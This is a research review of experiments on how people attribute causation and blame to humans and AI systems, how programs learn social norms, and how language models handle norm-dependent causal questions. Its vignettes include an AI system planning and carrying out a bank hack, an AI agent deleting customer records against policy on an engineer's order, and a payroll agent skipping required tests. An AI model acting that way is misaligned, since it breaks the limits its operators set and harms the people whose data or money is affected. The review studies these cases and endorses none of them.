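In the fifth experiment, the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hack, and an agentic tool, which carried it out. Eighty people read each version. When Brown ordered the hack, he was rated 89, the tool 57 and the model 52. When he asked only for money and the system chose the hack, the tool was rated 78, the model 69 and Brown 25. The tool was closer to the outcome and was rated higher than the model in both versions, which matches earlier work on pairs of people, but the difference was significant only in the second version.

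Brown's rating of 25 is also well below the 42 he received for the same request in the first experiment. Describing the AI in more detail seems to have made people see him as less of a cause, which matters to anyone writing an incident report. Carro and Lagnado report that dividing the AI into two components also lowered the AI's rating, from 79.5 to 68.7. They say they averaged the two components' ratings, but 68.7 is the language model's rating alone, and the average would be about 73.5.

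All five experiments use versions of one story about a bank. Effect sizes varied considerably between stories in the double-prevention experiments, so a story about a medical error or a lost database might produce quite different results.

### More blame, less blame or the same

Results from other studies appear to conflict on whether people blame machines more than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite research on automated vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human, and a study of mental health care in which people judged the two about equally.

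*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared how people judge a human, a firm and a robot for the same act. Each of the 513 participants read one version of a story in which Jarvis treats a farming company's potato fields with a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Many people fall ill if the season is dry, but nobody does if it is rainy. On the whole, participants thought the act equally wrong whoever did it, which suggests that they applied the same norm to all three. But participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm when people in the story fell ill.

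Participants even blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although the evidence is weak (p = .047 if the robot knew about the pollution and .078 if it did not). Stuart and Kneer suspect that when there is real harm, people look for a human who is responsible. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), a set of more than 80 experiments shows that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. If so, the robot should have received more blame when people fell ill, not less.

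Bertram Malle and colleagues have found that people blame machines more than humans, mainly in moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless somebody diverts it towards a single miner. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that thirteen studies by Malle's group found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms but blame humans less for doing nothing. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, also found similar norms but different degrees of blame in a dilemma about national security. The machine's appearance may matter too. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) describes a study in which people blamed mechanical-looking robots more for inaction than for action, but blamed humans, humanoid robots and AI systems without a body more for action.

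Part of the disagreement comes from comparing machines with people who did something different from what the machine did. In the first bank experiment, the AI got more blame than a user whose request was fairly innocent. But it got less blame than a person in the same role, for all four roles, which agrees with Stuart and Kneer. For carrying out an order to hack, for instance, average blame was 47 for the AI and 87 for the person.

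The setting probably explains some of the rest. Malle's group has suggested that people don't grant robots the same justifications as they grant humans. Most people understand why someone couldn't bring himself to send a train towards a miner, but they may not excuse a robot on the same grounds. Nobody has a comparable excuse for hacking a bank, so this difference wouldn't arise in that case.

### Are the norms themselves different?

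If people also expected different conduct from machines than from humans, that could explain more of the conflict. Blame ratings alone can't show whether they do, so researchers have to ask about the norms directly.

Chen and Xie put the mine-train dilemma to 1,002 adults in the United States. When a repairman was at the switch, 71.1% thought it permissible to divert the train, and the figure was the same for a robot. The figure for the robot fell to 61.8% when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed it. In another group, 62.9% thought it permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train. Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to leaving such a decision to a machine.

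They conclude that people apply stricter standards once they can see that humans designed a machine. The differences are modest, and some fall just short of statistical significance. Participants gave nearly the same answer for the programmed robot and its engineers, which suggests that mentioning the programming mattered more than whose conduct they were judging. Since somebody programs every robot, people could apply either standard to the same machine, depending on how the story describes it.

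*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of different norms. The researchers asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US how socially appropriate various decisions were, and paid a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encourages participants to report the shared norm instead of a personal opinion. In one game, a person divides a sum of money with a stranger or delegates the decision to a language model. Participants judged the model's offers less appropriate than a person's, although the most common response was the same for both. In another game, the recipient can enforce fairness by rejecting an offer, which leaves both sides with nothing. Participants judged a rejection no less appropriate from a language model than from a person.

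Different norms may therefore explain some differences in how people judge humans and machines, but probably not why Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot less.

### Norms for each kind of agent and role

A formal model needs to represent these differences. In the bank stories where one party orders the hack and the other carries it out, the loss would not have happened without both the order and the obedience. In the necessity-sufficiency model, the less probable of two such acts is the stronger cause, by the difference between their sampling probabilities. Suppose we treat the ratings as strengths from 0 to 1.

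- When Brown gives the order, his rating is 0.20 higher than the AI's, so giving the order must be 0.20 less probable than obeying it.
- When the AI gives the order, Brown's rating is 0.28 higher, so obeying the order must be 0.28 less probable than giving it.

No single pair of probabilities satisfies both conditions, so the model has to assign different probabilities to the same act depending on whether a person or an AI system performs it.

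This doesn't mean that people think it less wrong for an AI to hack a bank. Sampling probabilities also reflect what usually happens, and people may expect a machine to follow orders but expect a person to refuse to commit a crime. Carro and Lagnado similarly suggest that participants may treat an obedient AI as a reliable mechanism that passes on the effect of the user's instruction. If so, the ratings could change as people get used to AI systems that refuse such requests, even if the law stays the same. This is another reason to store statistical and prescriptive norms separately, as CP-logic does.

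Prescriptive norms also depend on an agent's role. A developer should test a system before releasing it, but nobody expects this of a user who types a request. A model could therefore attach each norm to an act, a kind of agent and a role. But with enough separate probabilities, a modeller could match almost any set of ratings. To avoid this, researchers could first measure the norms, perhaps with Niszczota and Antoniou's method, and then use them to predict a different group's causal ratings.

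Without such distinctions, a model fitted to judgements about people may go wrong when one of the agents is an AI. Suppose an engineer breaks company policy by ordering an AI agent to delete customer records, and the AI agent breaks the same policy by obeying. A model based on the earlier work with pairs of people would predict that most people will name the AI agent, because it carried out the deletion. The bank experiments suggest that they will name the engineer. But even if people are lenient towards obedient machines, the AI agent still broke the policy, and a report that omitted its breach would hide a fault that the company needs to fix.

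## How can a program learn which norms apply?

A program needs a representation of the company's policy to report that the AI agent broke it by obeying the engineer. In the models described so far, the model's builder supplies the norms. That is manageable for one rule about passwords, but people follow many norms and have never written most of them down. Researchers have therefore tried to build programs that learn norms from what people do, what they name as causes and how they judge particular cases.

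### What a program has to store

Malle and colleagues discuss what a robot would need to know about norms in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*. They define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it, so that is only a widespread preference. Queuing to order the coffee is a norm. For each norm, a program would have to store several things:

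- **Type.** A norm can prescribe, prohibit or permit an action.
- **Context.** When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they gave were specific to the scene.
- **Prevalence.** This is the proportion of people who comply.
- **Demand.** People insist on some norms more than others. An action may be merely "frowned upon" or it may be "forbidden", and when two norms conflict, the program should break the weaker one.
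- **Links to other norms.** People's norms for a place such as a library seem to form a network, with the most widely shared ones at the centre.

Prevalence and demand often rise and fall together, but when a norm is in decline, people may continue to demand behaviour that few of them still practise.

Malle and colleagues also mention a proposal to represent demand as a number from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), and prevalence as a confidence interval around that number. This seems a poor way to store prevalence. Almost everyone may agree that a speed limit is binding even though half of them break it, and a wide interval could mean either that many drivers disobey the limit or that the program has seen very few drivers.

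A drawback of the definition is that it may exclude rules that affect people's causal judgments. Professors in the pen story take pens all the time, so the rule against taking them arguably fails the requirement that enough people comply. Yet that rule raised the professor's causal rating. A program that judges conduct should record how many people obey a rule, but still count it as a rule when few do.

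### Norms written by hand

The obvious way to give a program norms is to write them down. Written norms are available before anything goes wrong, anyone can inspect them, and a program that stores them explicitly can detect when two conflict.

A program that knows "in situation C, do A" still has to recognise C, which may depend on the place, the time, the event, who is present and in what role. Written instructions always leave some of this out. For example, the company's rule that the agent must test every update may leave it unclear whether correcting a spelling mistake in a comment counts. A program that compared every possible action with every prohibition would also soon have too much to compute. Malle and colleagues suggest confining a robot to a limited setting, such as a nursing home. They recommend that designers write a starting set of norms for the robot's role, which the robot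 then revises through experience.

A program can learn norms from instructions, people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval, but each of these sources is incomplete. People who comply with a prohibition usually do nothing that an observer would notice, and they are seldom praised for it. Behaviour can also reflect desire rather than a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing reflects a norm. One clue is that people queue even though everybody would prefer to be served at once.

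### Inferring a norm from behaviour

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) calculate how likely it is that a norm explains people's behaviour. In their model, both desires and norms can cause a person's actions. Desires vary from person to person, but everyone in the setting shares the norm, so if several people do the same tedious thing, a norm becomes a better explanation than a coincidence of tastes.

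Suppose a traveller in a foreign canteen wonders whether people there are supposed to return their trays. She starts with a probability of 0.3 that such a norm exists. If it does, she expects 95% of people to return their trays. If it doesn't, she expects 50% to do so because they feel like it. (All these numbers are made up.) She then sees three people return their trays. Bayes' rule compares how well each possibility predicts what she saw:

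P(norm) = (0.3 × 0.95³) / (0.3 × 0.95³ + 0.7 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.75

A fourth person leaves a tray on the table. The chance of that is 0.05 if the norm exists and 0.5 if it doesn't:

P(norm) = (0.3 × 0.95³ × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.95³ × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5³ × 0.5) ≈ 0.23

One violation outweighs three acts of compliance because the norm makes a violation ten times less likely but each act of compliance only 1.9 times more likely.

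Now a bystander tells the fourth person to take the tray back. If people would do this 40% of the time when the norm applies and 5% of the time when it doesn't, the probability that it applies rises again, to 0.70. People's desires also affect the probability. If 90% of people would return their trays even without a norm, the three returned trays raise it only from 0.3 to 0.34.

The same calculation gives a badly wrong answer for the payroll agent, which skips its required test nine times out of ten. With the traveller's numbers, two skipped tests lower the probability that a rule exists from 0.3 to about 0.004, although the company has the rule in writing. The formula also treats each observation as independent, but a thousand copies of one AI system that all behave alike provide much less evidence of a norm than a thousand people who do.

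### Do people reason this way?

Tan and Ong tested their model on 200 people in the United States. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray, and Casey may or may not ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops some paper in the street, and Darcy may or may not object. Some participants estimated how likely the norm and the desires were, and how people would act with and without them. Tan and Ong put these estimates into the model and used it to predict what other participants would conclude from the characters' behaviour. The tests of causal strength mostly lacked this kind of separate measurement.

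The researchers compared several versions of the model. The table shows how closely each version's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements about norms and desires.

| Version of the model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
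| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The model without desires did badly in both stories. The case for including norms is weaker, because in the tray story the version with desires alone did as well as the fullest version. Tan and Ong prefer the fullest version, partly because participants said that a norm would change both what people want and what they do. They also point out that many participants were sure of the norm before anybody acted, so compliance could do little to make them surer. They suggest using a setting so alien that participants have no idea what its norms are.

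Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, using animations of cartoon characters who might or might not have a norm of moving in straight lines. Participants initially gave the norm a probability of about 0.5. In the third experiment, their average probability was 0.32 after they saw a quarter of the characters move in straight lines, 0.57 after half did, 0.75 after three quarters did and 0.85 after all did. They were more tolerant of exceptions than our traveller. If she had started from 0.5 and seen three people comply and one not, she would have given the norm a probability of 0.41.

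The most accurate model in this experiment treated norms and desires as independent, contrary to Tan and Ong's conclusion, though it was only slightly more accurate than the fullest version. Both studies support the idea that people update their beliefs about norms in a roughly Bayesian way, but their results differ on whether people think norms shape desires.

### Programs that try it

A program has to consider many possible norms at once. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built a simulated world where agents eat apples, which stop growing back if the river gets too dirty. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them and kept a probability for each of 68 candidate norms.

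With five norms in force, the newcomer had found 83% of them after 300 steps. But only 32% of the norms it had become confident of were in force. Some of the false ones overlapped logically with true ones. Others concerned situations that never arose. For example, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the other agents kept the river clean and it never saw them move when it was that dirty. It also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around to pay and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence that the duty did not exist.

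In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to seven language models. Each model controlled a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café, that had one hidden norm about, for example, which direction to walk or what shape the queue should take. The norms were arbitrary so that a model couldn't recall them from its training. A red cross appeared on anyone who broke the norm. After 200 steps, the researchers tested whether the newcomer could complete errands without any violations.

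The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty lay in discovering the norm rather than following it. This is a strong practical reason to write norms down where possible. The best human performance was 88%, but that figure uses the best result for each norm, so it overstates how well the participants did.

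The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody could go within six squares of a member of another group. Other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but it gave up the belief only after receiving a penalty itself. A Bayesian learner given the fact that every violation brings a penalty would have dropped the belief after the first of those moves. The test may be partly responsible, because each model could see only the last ten steps and a running list of violations, and so lost sight of earlier compliance.

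Some researchers combine the two approaches. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model supplies the situation-specific parts of a probabilistic model, which then draws the inferences. The same method can also be used to infer what relationship two people have, which often determines the norms between them.

### From named causes back to norms

If people tend to name a broken norm as the cause of an event, then the causes they name should reveal their norms. Kayser and Nouioua, in *About Norms and Causes*, apply this idea to driving. They borrow an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which somebody lights a cigarette and there is an explosion. People blame a gas leak if this happens at home, but they blame the smoking if it happens at an oil refinery. Each answer points to the norm that somebody or something violated.

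Kayser and Nouioua studied 73 reports that drivers had written after car accidents. They decided by hand what a normal reader would take to be the basic cause in each, and wrote 74 rules from which a program should be able to derive the same answers. In one report, a driver stops to let a fire engine through and the car behind runs into him. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

1. The second car is following the first, and the first car stops.
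2. A driver must stop if the car in front stops, unless the vehicle is out of control.
3. Nothing in the report suggests that the second car was out of control, so its driver had a duty to stop and was able to.
4. The second car hit the first, so it did not stop.
5. The cause is therefore the second driver's failure to stop.

Under these rules, an agent's failure counts as a basic cause only if the agent had a duty to act and was able to, but did not. The ability condition prevents the program from stopping too early. For instance, a driver swerves to avoid a child who has run into the road, and hits a parked car. He has broken the norm that drivers must keep control of their vehicles, but breaking that norm could explain almost any accident. He also had a more important duty not to hit the child, so Kayser and Nouioua trace the accident to the norm that people must not run into the road.

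The method yields norms specific enough to use, but Kayser and Nouioua derived them by hand and had not yet tried the rules on new reports. Drivers also tend to describe accidents in ways that excuse themselves. Kayser and Nouioua accept this bias because they want the norms drivers have in mind, and even a bad excuse appeals to a norm the writer expects the reader to share.

A more serious difficulty is that, in the experiments on explanation, people tend to cite the more normal of two events when either would have been enough for the outcome. In those cases, a program that always treated the cited cause as a violation would learn the opposite of the actual norm. The program needs information about whether the accident required both events before it can interpret the driver's choice of cause.

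### Asking whether a rule was broken

Another approach is to show people examples, ask them to label the violations and train a program on the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that this gives different results from asking people only about the facts and letting the program apply the rule, even though the second method might seem equally good and more objective.

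Researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they used 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people said only whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another twenty saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

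People who answered only the factual questions gave answers that implied more violations under all four rules than people who saw the rule. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Part of the gap might come from the method, since a careless "yes" to any one of three questions counted as a violation. But people who saw the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Telling the factual group what the judgements were for, such as whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", didn't remove the difference.

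The rule in the pen story, by contrast, had no real effect on whether people thought the professor took a pen. That fact was clear, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a dog is "large". Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a mistaken accusation, unlike a mistaken description, can harm somebody.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements about violations. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the comments, switching to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.54%, compared with 2.12% for switching to a larger model.

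These results matter to anyone who uses a language model to check an AI agent's messages for, say, confidential information and counts each detection as a breach. But they don't show that the harsher verdicts are wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first. Nobody in their study judged an AI system, and people might see less reason to give a machine the benefit of the doubt.

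### What behaviour cannot reveal

Every method that learns from behaviour faces an identification problem: different explanations fit the same observations perfectly. If Bailey leaves the tray on the table, he may not care about returning it, or he may care but have forgotten. More observations can help only if we already assume something about how people act on their values.

Let R be how much a person values each outcome, and let p be the way she chooses actions given her values. We observe only the result, p(R). Someone with the opposite values, −R, who always picks the action that serves him worst would do the same things as someone with values R who always picks the best action, so no amount of behaviour could tell them apart. We dismiss the first description as absurd because of an assumption that we can't get from observing behaviour.

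Less extreme versions of the problem are common. The farmer who often failed to pay the cleaner may have had a duty that was hard to fulfil, or no duty at all. The payroll agent's behaviour is equally consistent with ignoring a strict rule and with having no rule to follow. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer assumed that agents who know a norm usually manage to follow it, and the traveller's figure of 95% relies on a similar assumption.

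A designer therefore has to add normative assumptions, which specify how behaviour counts as evidence of what people value. For example, a program could assume that regret reveals what a person wanted. If Bailey later says that he should have returned the tray, that is evidence that he forgot rather than that he didn't care. But people usually hide their regret when a relative gives them an unwelcome present, so the assumption needs exceptions. The designer could ask people when their expressions of regret are sincere, but would then have to assume that their answers are reliable.

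Treating disapproval as evidence of a violation is also an assumption. It is safe in NormGym because the researchers made the red cross appear after every violation and at no other time. In an office, people also criticise colleagues they dislike who have broken no norm. Behaviour can't confirm such assumptions, so designers should state them and check whether people would accept the resulting norms on reflection.

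### Groups that disagree and norms that change

A program can also go wrong by pooling data from people who have different norms. Suppose one office requires staff to test software updates and another lets them choose. A program sees 19 of 20 people run the test in the first office and 10 of 20 in the second. With the traveller's numbers, the first office's data alone make a norm almost certain. But if the program pools the data from both offices, the probability of a norm falls to about 0.0005, and it will excuse the one person who broke the first office's rule. Malle and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a robot watches a classroom and infers from the pupils' behaviour that the teacher is breaking the rules. A program can avoid that error only if it learns which roles each norm applies to.

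Sometimes people within one group disagree. If half its members think an act is fine and half think it is outrageous, the average opinion is the same as in a group where everyone is mildly uneasy. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* models agents that represent a norm as a whole distribution of attitudes, which keeps the average separate from the degree of consensus. Labels also need to show the spread of opinion. Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgements about violations to vary between cultures and over time, and note that many large datasets have only a handful of labels for each item, too few to show how much people disagree.

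A Bayesian learner can take longer to detect a new norm than to detect that an old one has gone. If the traveller has seen 20 people in a row return their trays, six in a row who don't will persuade her that the norm has gone. But if there was no norm at first and 10 of 20 people returned their trays, she will have to see 28 people in a row comply with a new norm before she thinks it more likely than not that the norm exists. A program that gives less weight to old observations will detect a new norm sooner, but it will also forget norms that seldom apply. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists methods that let agents adjust gradually to shifting norms without relearning everything.

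People also adapt to norms unevenly. In *Learning how to behave*, Hertz (2021) had participants play a game with computer-controlled players whose behaviour followed various norms. Participants usually adapted when they met a new norm, but a norm of actively harming others was resistant to change. They also learned faster from actions than from omissions.

Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with newcomers who had to learn the norms by watching. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the duties died out even with lifetimes of 600 steps. This was partly because each duty applied to only two of the six agents, which gave newcomers few examples to learn from. Similarly, AI agents might lose the duty to ask before deleting records, since it arises only when there is something to delete.

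## Do language models reproduce human causal judgements that depend on norms?

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people state rules, break them and argue about who caused what, whereas a program that learns norms by watching other agents starts with little more than a list of candidate rules. The language model may therefore have picked up the human tendency to name the rule-breaker as the cause. Researchers have tested this by giving models the stories that psychologists wrote for human participants.

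### Early tests with published stories

BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a causal judgement task in which the model must answer questions about short stories as a typical person would. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) traces the task's 190 stories to 30 papers that reported experiments with people. The correct answer to each question is the one most people gave. BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks, kept 187 of the stories. Of these, 141 come with a question about causes and 46 with a question about whether somebody did something intentionally.

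People scored 69.6% on average on this version, and the best person scored 100%. The average is low because the test counts only the majority's answer as correct. If 70% of people call somebody the cause, the correct answer is "yes" and the other 30% are marked wrong. A model that scores above 70% therefore matches the majority more often than the average person does, but it doesn't necessarily reason better about causes.

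In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared what influenced people's causal judgements with what influenced language models'. They collected 144 stories from 20 papers and asked 25 people to answer yes or no to each. They labelled 46 stories "ambiguous" because people were almost evenly divided. GPT-4 matched the human label (yes, no or ambiguous) in 43.1% of stories, the highest score of any model, but guessing would score about a third.

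Nie and colleagues measured the effect of normality by subtracting the average proportion of "yes" answers when the event in question was normal from the average when it was abnormal. The difference was about 25 percentage points for people and larger for text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. The smaller models did not say "yes" more often when the event was abnormal. People also said "yes" more often in stories about prescriptive norms than in stories about statistical ones. GPT-4 and Claude did the same, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT said "yes" more often in the stories about statistical norms. These averages come from different sets of stories, so features other than the norm may contribute. But people and models read the same stories, so the opposite results for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT still need an explanation.

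The larger models seem to have understood the stories but weighted the facts differently than people did. Given a few examples, text-davinci-002 identified features such as the type of norm with 85.5% accuracy. In ten stories where GPT-4's judgement of the cause differed from people's, its explanations never misstated the facts.

### A language model for the facts and a rule for the verdict

Zhang and colleagues built a system called HCR-Reasoner, which leaves most of this weighing to an algorithm. It has three stages:

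1. A language model lists the events in the story, when each happened, and which one the question is about.
2. For each possible cause, the model answers five yes-or-no questions. Was it an actual cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition? Was it necessary for the outcome? Was it sufficient, whatever the other events? Did it violate a statistical or prescriptive norm? Was it intended, which here means that somebody knowingly did something with a foreseeable bad result?
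3. An algorithm turns these answers into a verdict.

The algorithm distinguishes four cases:

- If the event was both necessary and sufficient, the verdict is "yes".
- If it was sufficient but not necessary, the earliest such event is the cause. If several happened at once, a language model compares how responsible each was, given the norms and intentions, and the verdict is "yes" if no other event was more responsible.
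- If it was an actual cause but not sufficient, the verdict is "yes" if it violated a norm or was intended. Otherwise, a language model compares the events by their timing, and the verdict is "yes" only if this event was the most responsible.
- If it was neither an actual cause nor sufficient, the verdict is "no".

This works for the pen story. Each act was necessary but not sufficient for the shortage, so the professor counts as a cause because he broke the rule. The assistant broke no rule and presumably didn't foresee the shortage. If they took their pens at the same time, timing doesn't make either of them more responsible, so she doesn't count as a cause.

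The algorithm works less well for some other experiments. When Lauren was the only person to log in and the mainframe crashed, her login was necessary and sufficient for the crash, so the algorithm would call her the cause, but participants tended to deny that she was. When either of two acts would have been enough to produce the outcome, people tend to choose the more normal one as the cause, whereas comparing responsibility is likely to pick out the one that broke a rule.

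The algorithm also leaves the comparisons to a language model, which can make them inconsistently. In one published explanation, a man's slip on a wet patch was the most responsible event because it came last. In another, Zoe's login was more responsible than Alice's because it came first.

### Janet, Kate and the unoiled machine

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a story about two factory employees. Janet works in maintenance and is responsible for oiling the machines. Kate works in human resources. She knows how to oil the machines, but is not responsible for doing so if Janet doesn't. One day Janet forgets to oil an important machine. Kate notices and doesn't oil it either, and it breaks down a few days later. Did Kate's not oiling the machine cause the breakdown?

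At the first stage, the language model lists Janet's omission, then Kate's, then the breakdown, and marks Kate's omission as the subject of the question. At the second stage, it gives these answers:

| Question | Janet's omission | Kate's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cause? | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary? | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient? | No | No |
| Violated a norm? | Yes | No |
| Intended? | No | Yes |

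The machine would have kept working if either woman had oiled it, so each omission was necessary and neither was sufficient. The algorithm then checks whether Kate's omission violated a norm or was intended. Kate knew that the machine had no oil and chose not to add any, so the algorithm returns "yes", which matches the human answer.

The verdict therefore depends on what Kate knew, not on a norm. Based only on the stated duties, Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking would probably give the opposite answer, because it isn't normal for someone in human resources to oil machines. A defender of the ranking could reply that anyone who notices the problem ought to act. But HCR-Reasoner outputs "yes" whether or not Kate had such a duty, so a model can get this question right without recognising any norm that applies to her.

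### How accurate the system is

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues built HCR-Bench, a set of 1,093 questions with annotated answers at each stage. The table shows the percentage of final verdicts each model got right. The first three columns give results for answering directly, after an instruction to think step by step, and after three worked examples. The others give results with the first stage of HCR-Reasoner, the first two, and all three.

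| Model | Direct | Step by step | Worked examples | Stage 1 | Stages 1–2 | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7 | 61.9 | 62.9 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5 | 64.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 65.4 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
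| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.5 | 66.5 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | – | – | 56.2 | 56.1 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | – | – | 58.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 |

Since 53.8% of the correct answers are "yes", a program that always answered "yes" would do almost as well as QwQ-32B on its own. The full system raised every model's score by 2 to 13 percentage points. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which are built to reason at length before answering, had the lowest scores without it and gained the most.

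For most models, listing the events and answering the five questions helped little unless the algorithm then produced the verdict. GPT-4o scored 58.5% with the first two stages alone and 68.1% with the algorithm added. Qwen2.5-72B, however, did slightly better without the algorithm.

GPT-4 had the highest score, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that it used a shortcut. They examined how much each second-stage answer contributed to a correct verdict. GPT-4's success depended heavily on whether it had correctly judged the event to be necessary, and too little on whether it had correctly identified an actual cause. By their analysis, only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned faithfully.

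### Where the correct answers come from

HCR-Bench contains much less human evidence than its size suggests. Zhang and colleagues started with the 187 stories in BIG-Bench Hard and removed 54, mostly because they asked about intention, which left 133. They wrote 30 more questions by asking about a different event in an existing story and updating the answer by hand. GPT-4o then rewrote 155 of these 163 items six times each, producing the other 930 items. It moved each story to a new setting, added or removed details, and kept the original answer.

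No new participants rated the rewritten stories. The researchers checked 310 of them by hand and found only two that lacked necessary information, so the rewriting seems to have preserved the logic. But people can judge two stories differently even when the logic is the same, as they did with the lactose and allergy stories about double prevention. Even if most people call a wire the cause of a short circuit, they might not say the same about its counterpart in another setting.

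Zhang and colleagues asked four people to answer 100 of the questions. The four scored between 60% and 69%, compared with the average of 69.6% on BIG-Bench Hard. Four people are too few to show what the majority thinks of any one story.

The benchmark also favours HCR-Reasoner. To check the rewritten stories, the researchers ran their annotations through the system's own algorithm, and it gave the recorded answer every time. A model that agrees with the annotators at the second stage is therefore almost certain to get the verdict right. A short rule written without seeing the answers would be unlikely to match the majority in every original story. The researchers report refining the annotations repeatedly, so they may have fitted them to the answers. The improvement in the last column shows that models do better when given the rule that fits the test, but it is weaker evidence that people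 use that rule.

One annotation shows how much room there is for such fitting. Tom tells his gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one fertiliser. Alex mistakenly tells Benni that it is in the green can, which contains a different chemical, and the plants exposed to both chemicals dry out. Benni followed Alex's instruction but unknowingly broke Tom's. The annotators took Alex's instruction as the relevant norm, which Benni did not violate, so the algorithm outputs that he did not cause the damage. It would have output the opposite if they had chosen Tom's instruction.

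The results on the original BIG-Bench Hard stories are better evidence, because those answers came from experiments. On the questions about causes, HCR-Reasoner raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.5% to 74.6%, averaged over ten runs. A fairer test would use stories that nobody had consulted when writing the rule.

Yes-or-no answers also hide many of the effects that the formal models try to explain. In the pen story, people rated the assistant as more of a cause when professors were allowed to take pens too, but the rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale. A test that converted ratings into yes or no would record "no" both times and miss the change. A language model could score perfectly on such a test even if it had no tendency to judge one person as less of a cause because another broke a rule.

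### Sensitivity to norms or familiarity with the stories

These stories may also have been in the models' training data. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that OpenAI found parts of BIG-Bench in the training data of one of its models and decided not to evaluate the model on that benchmark. According to the same passage, OpenAI also deliberately added problems from two mathematics collections. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same addition, so the model was evidently GPT-4. We don't know whether the causal stories were in the parts OpenAI found, but if GPT-4 had memorised their answers, it should have scored far above 62.5%.

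Models could still be familiar with the published findings without remembering each answer. If familiarity helped, they should do worse on rewritten stories. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on questions about causes fell for every model, but this is true only when the models used HCR-Reasoner. When they answered directly, the two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude did 1 to 4 points worse on HCR-Bench than on the original questions, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better. The falls are hard to interpret because the rewriting also made the stories harder. For example, one original states that a machine will short-circuit if both wires touch the battery, but the new version leaves readers to infer the equivalent fact.

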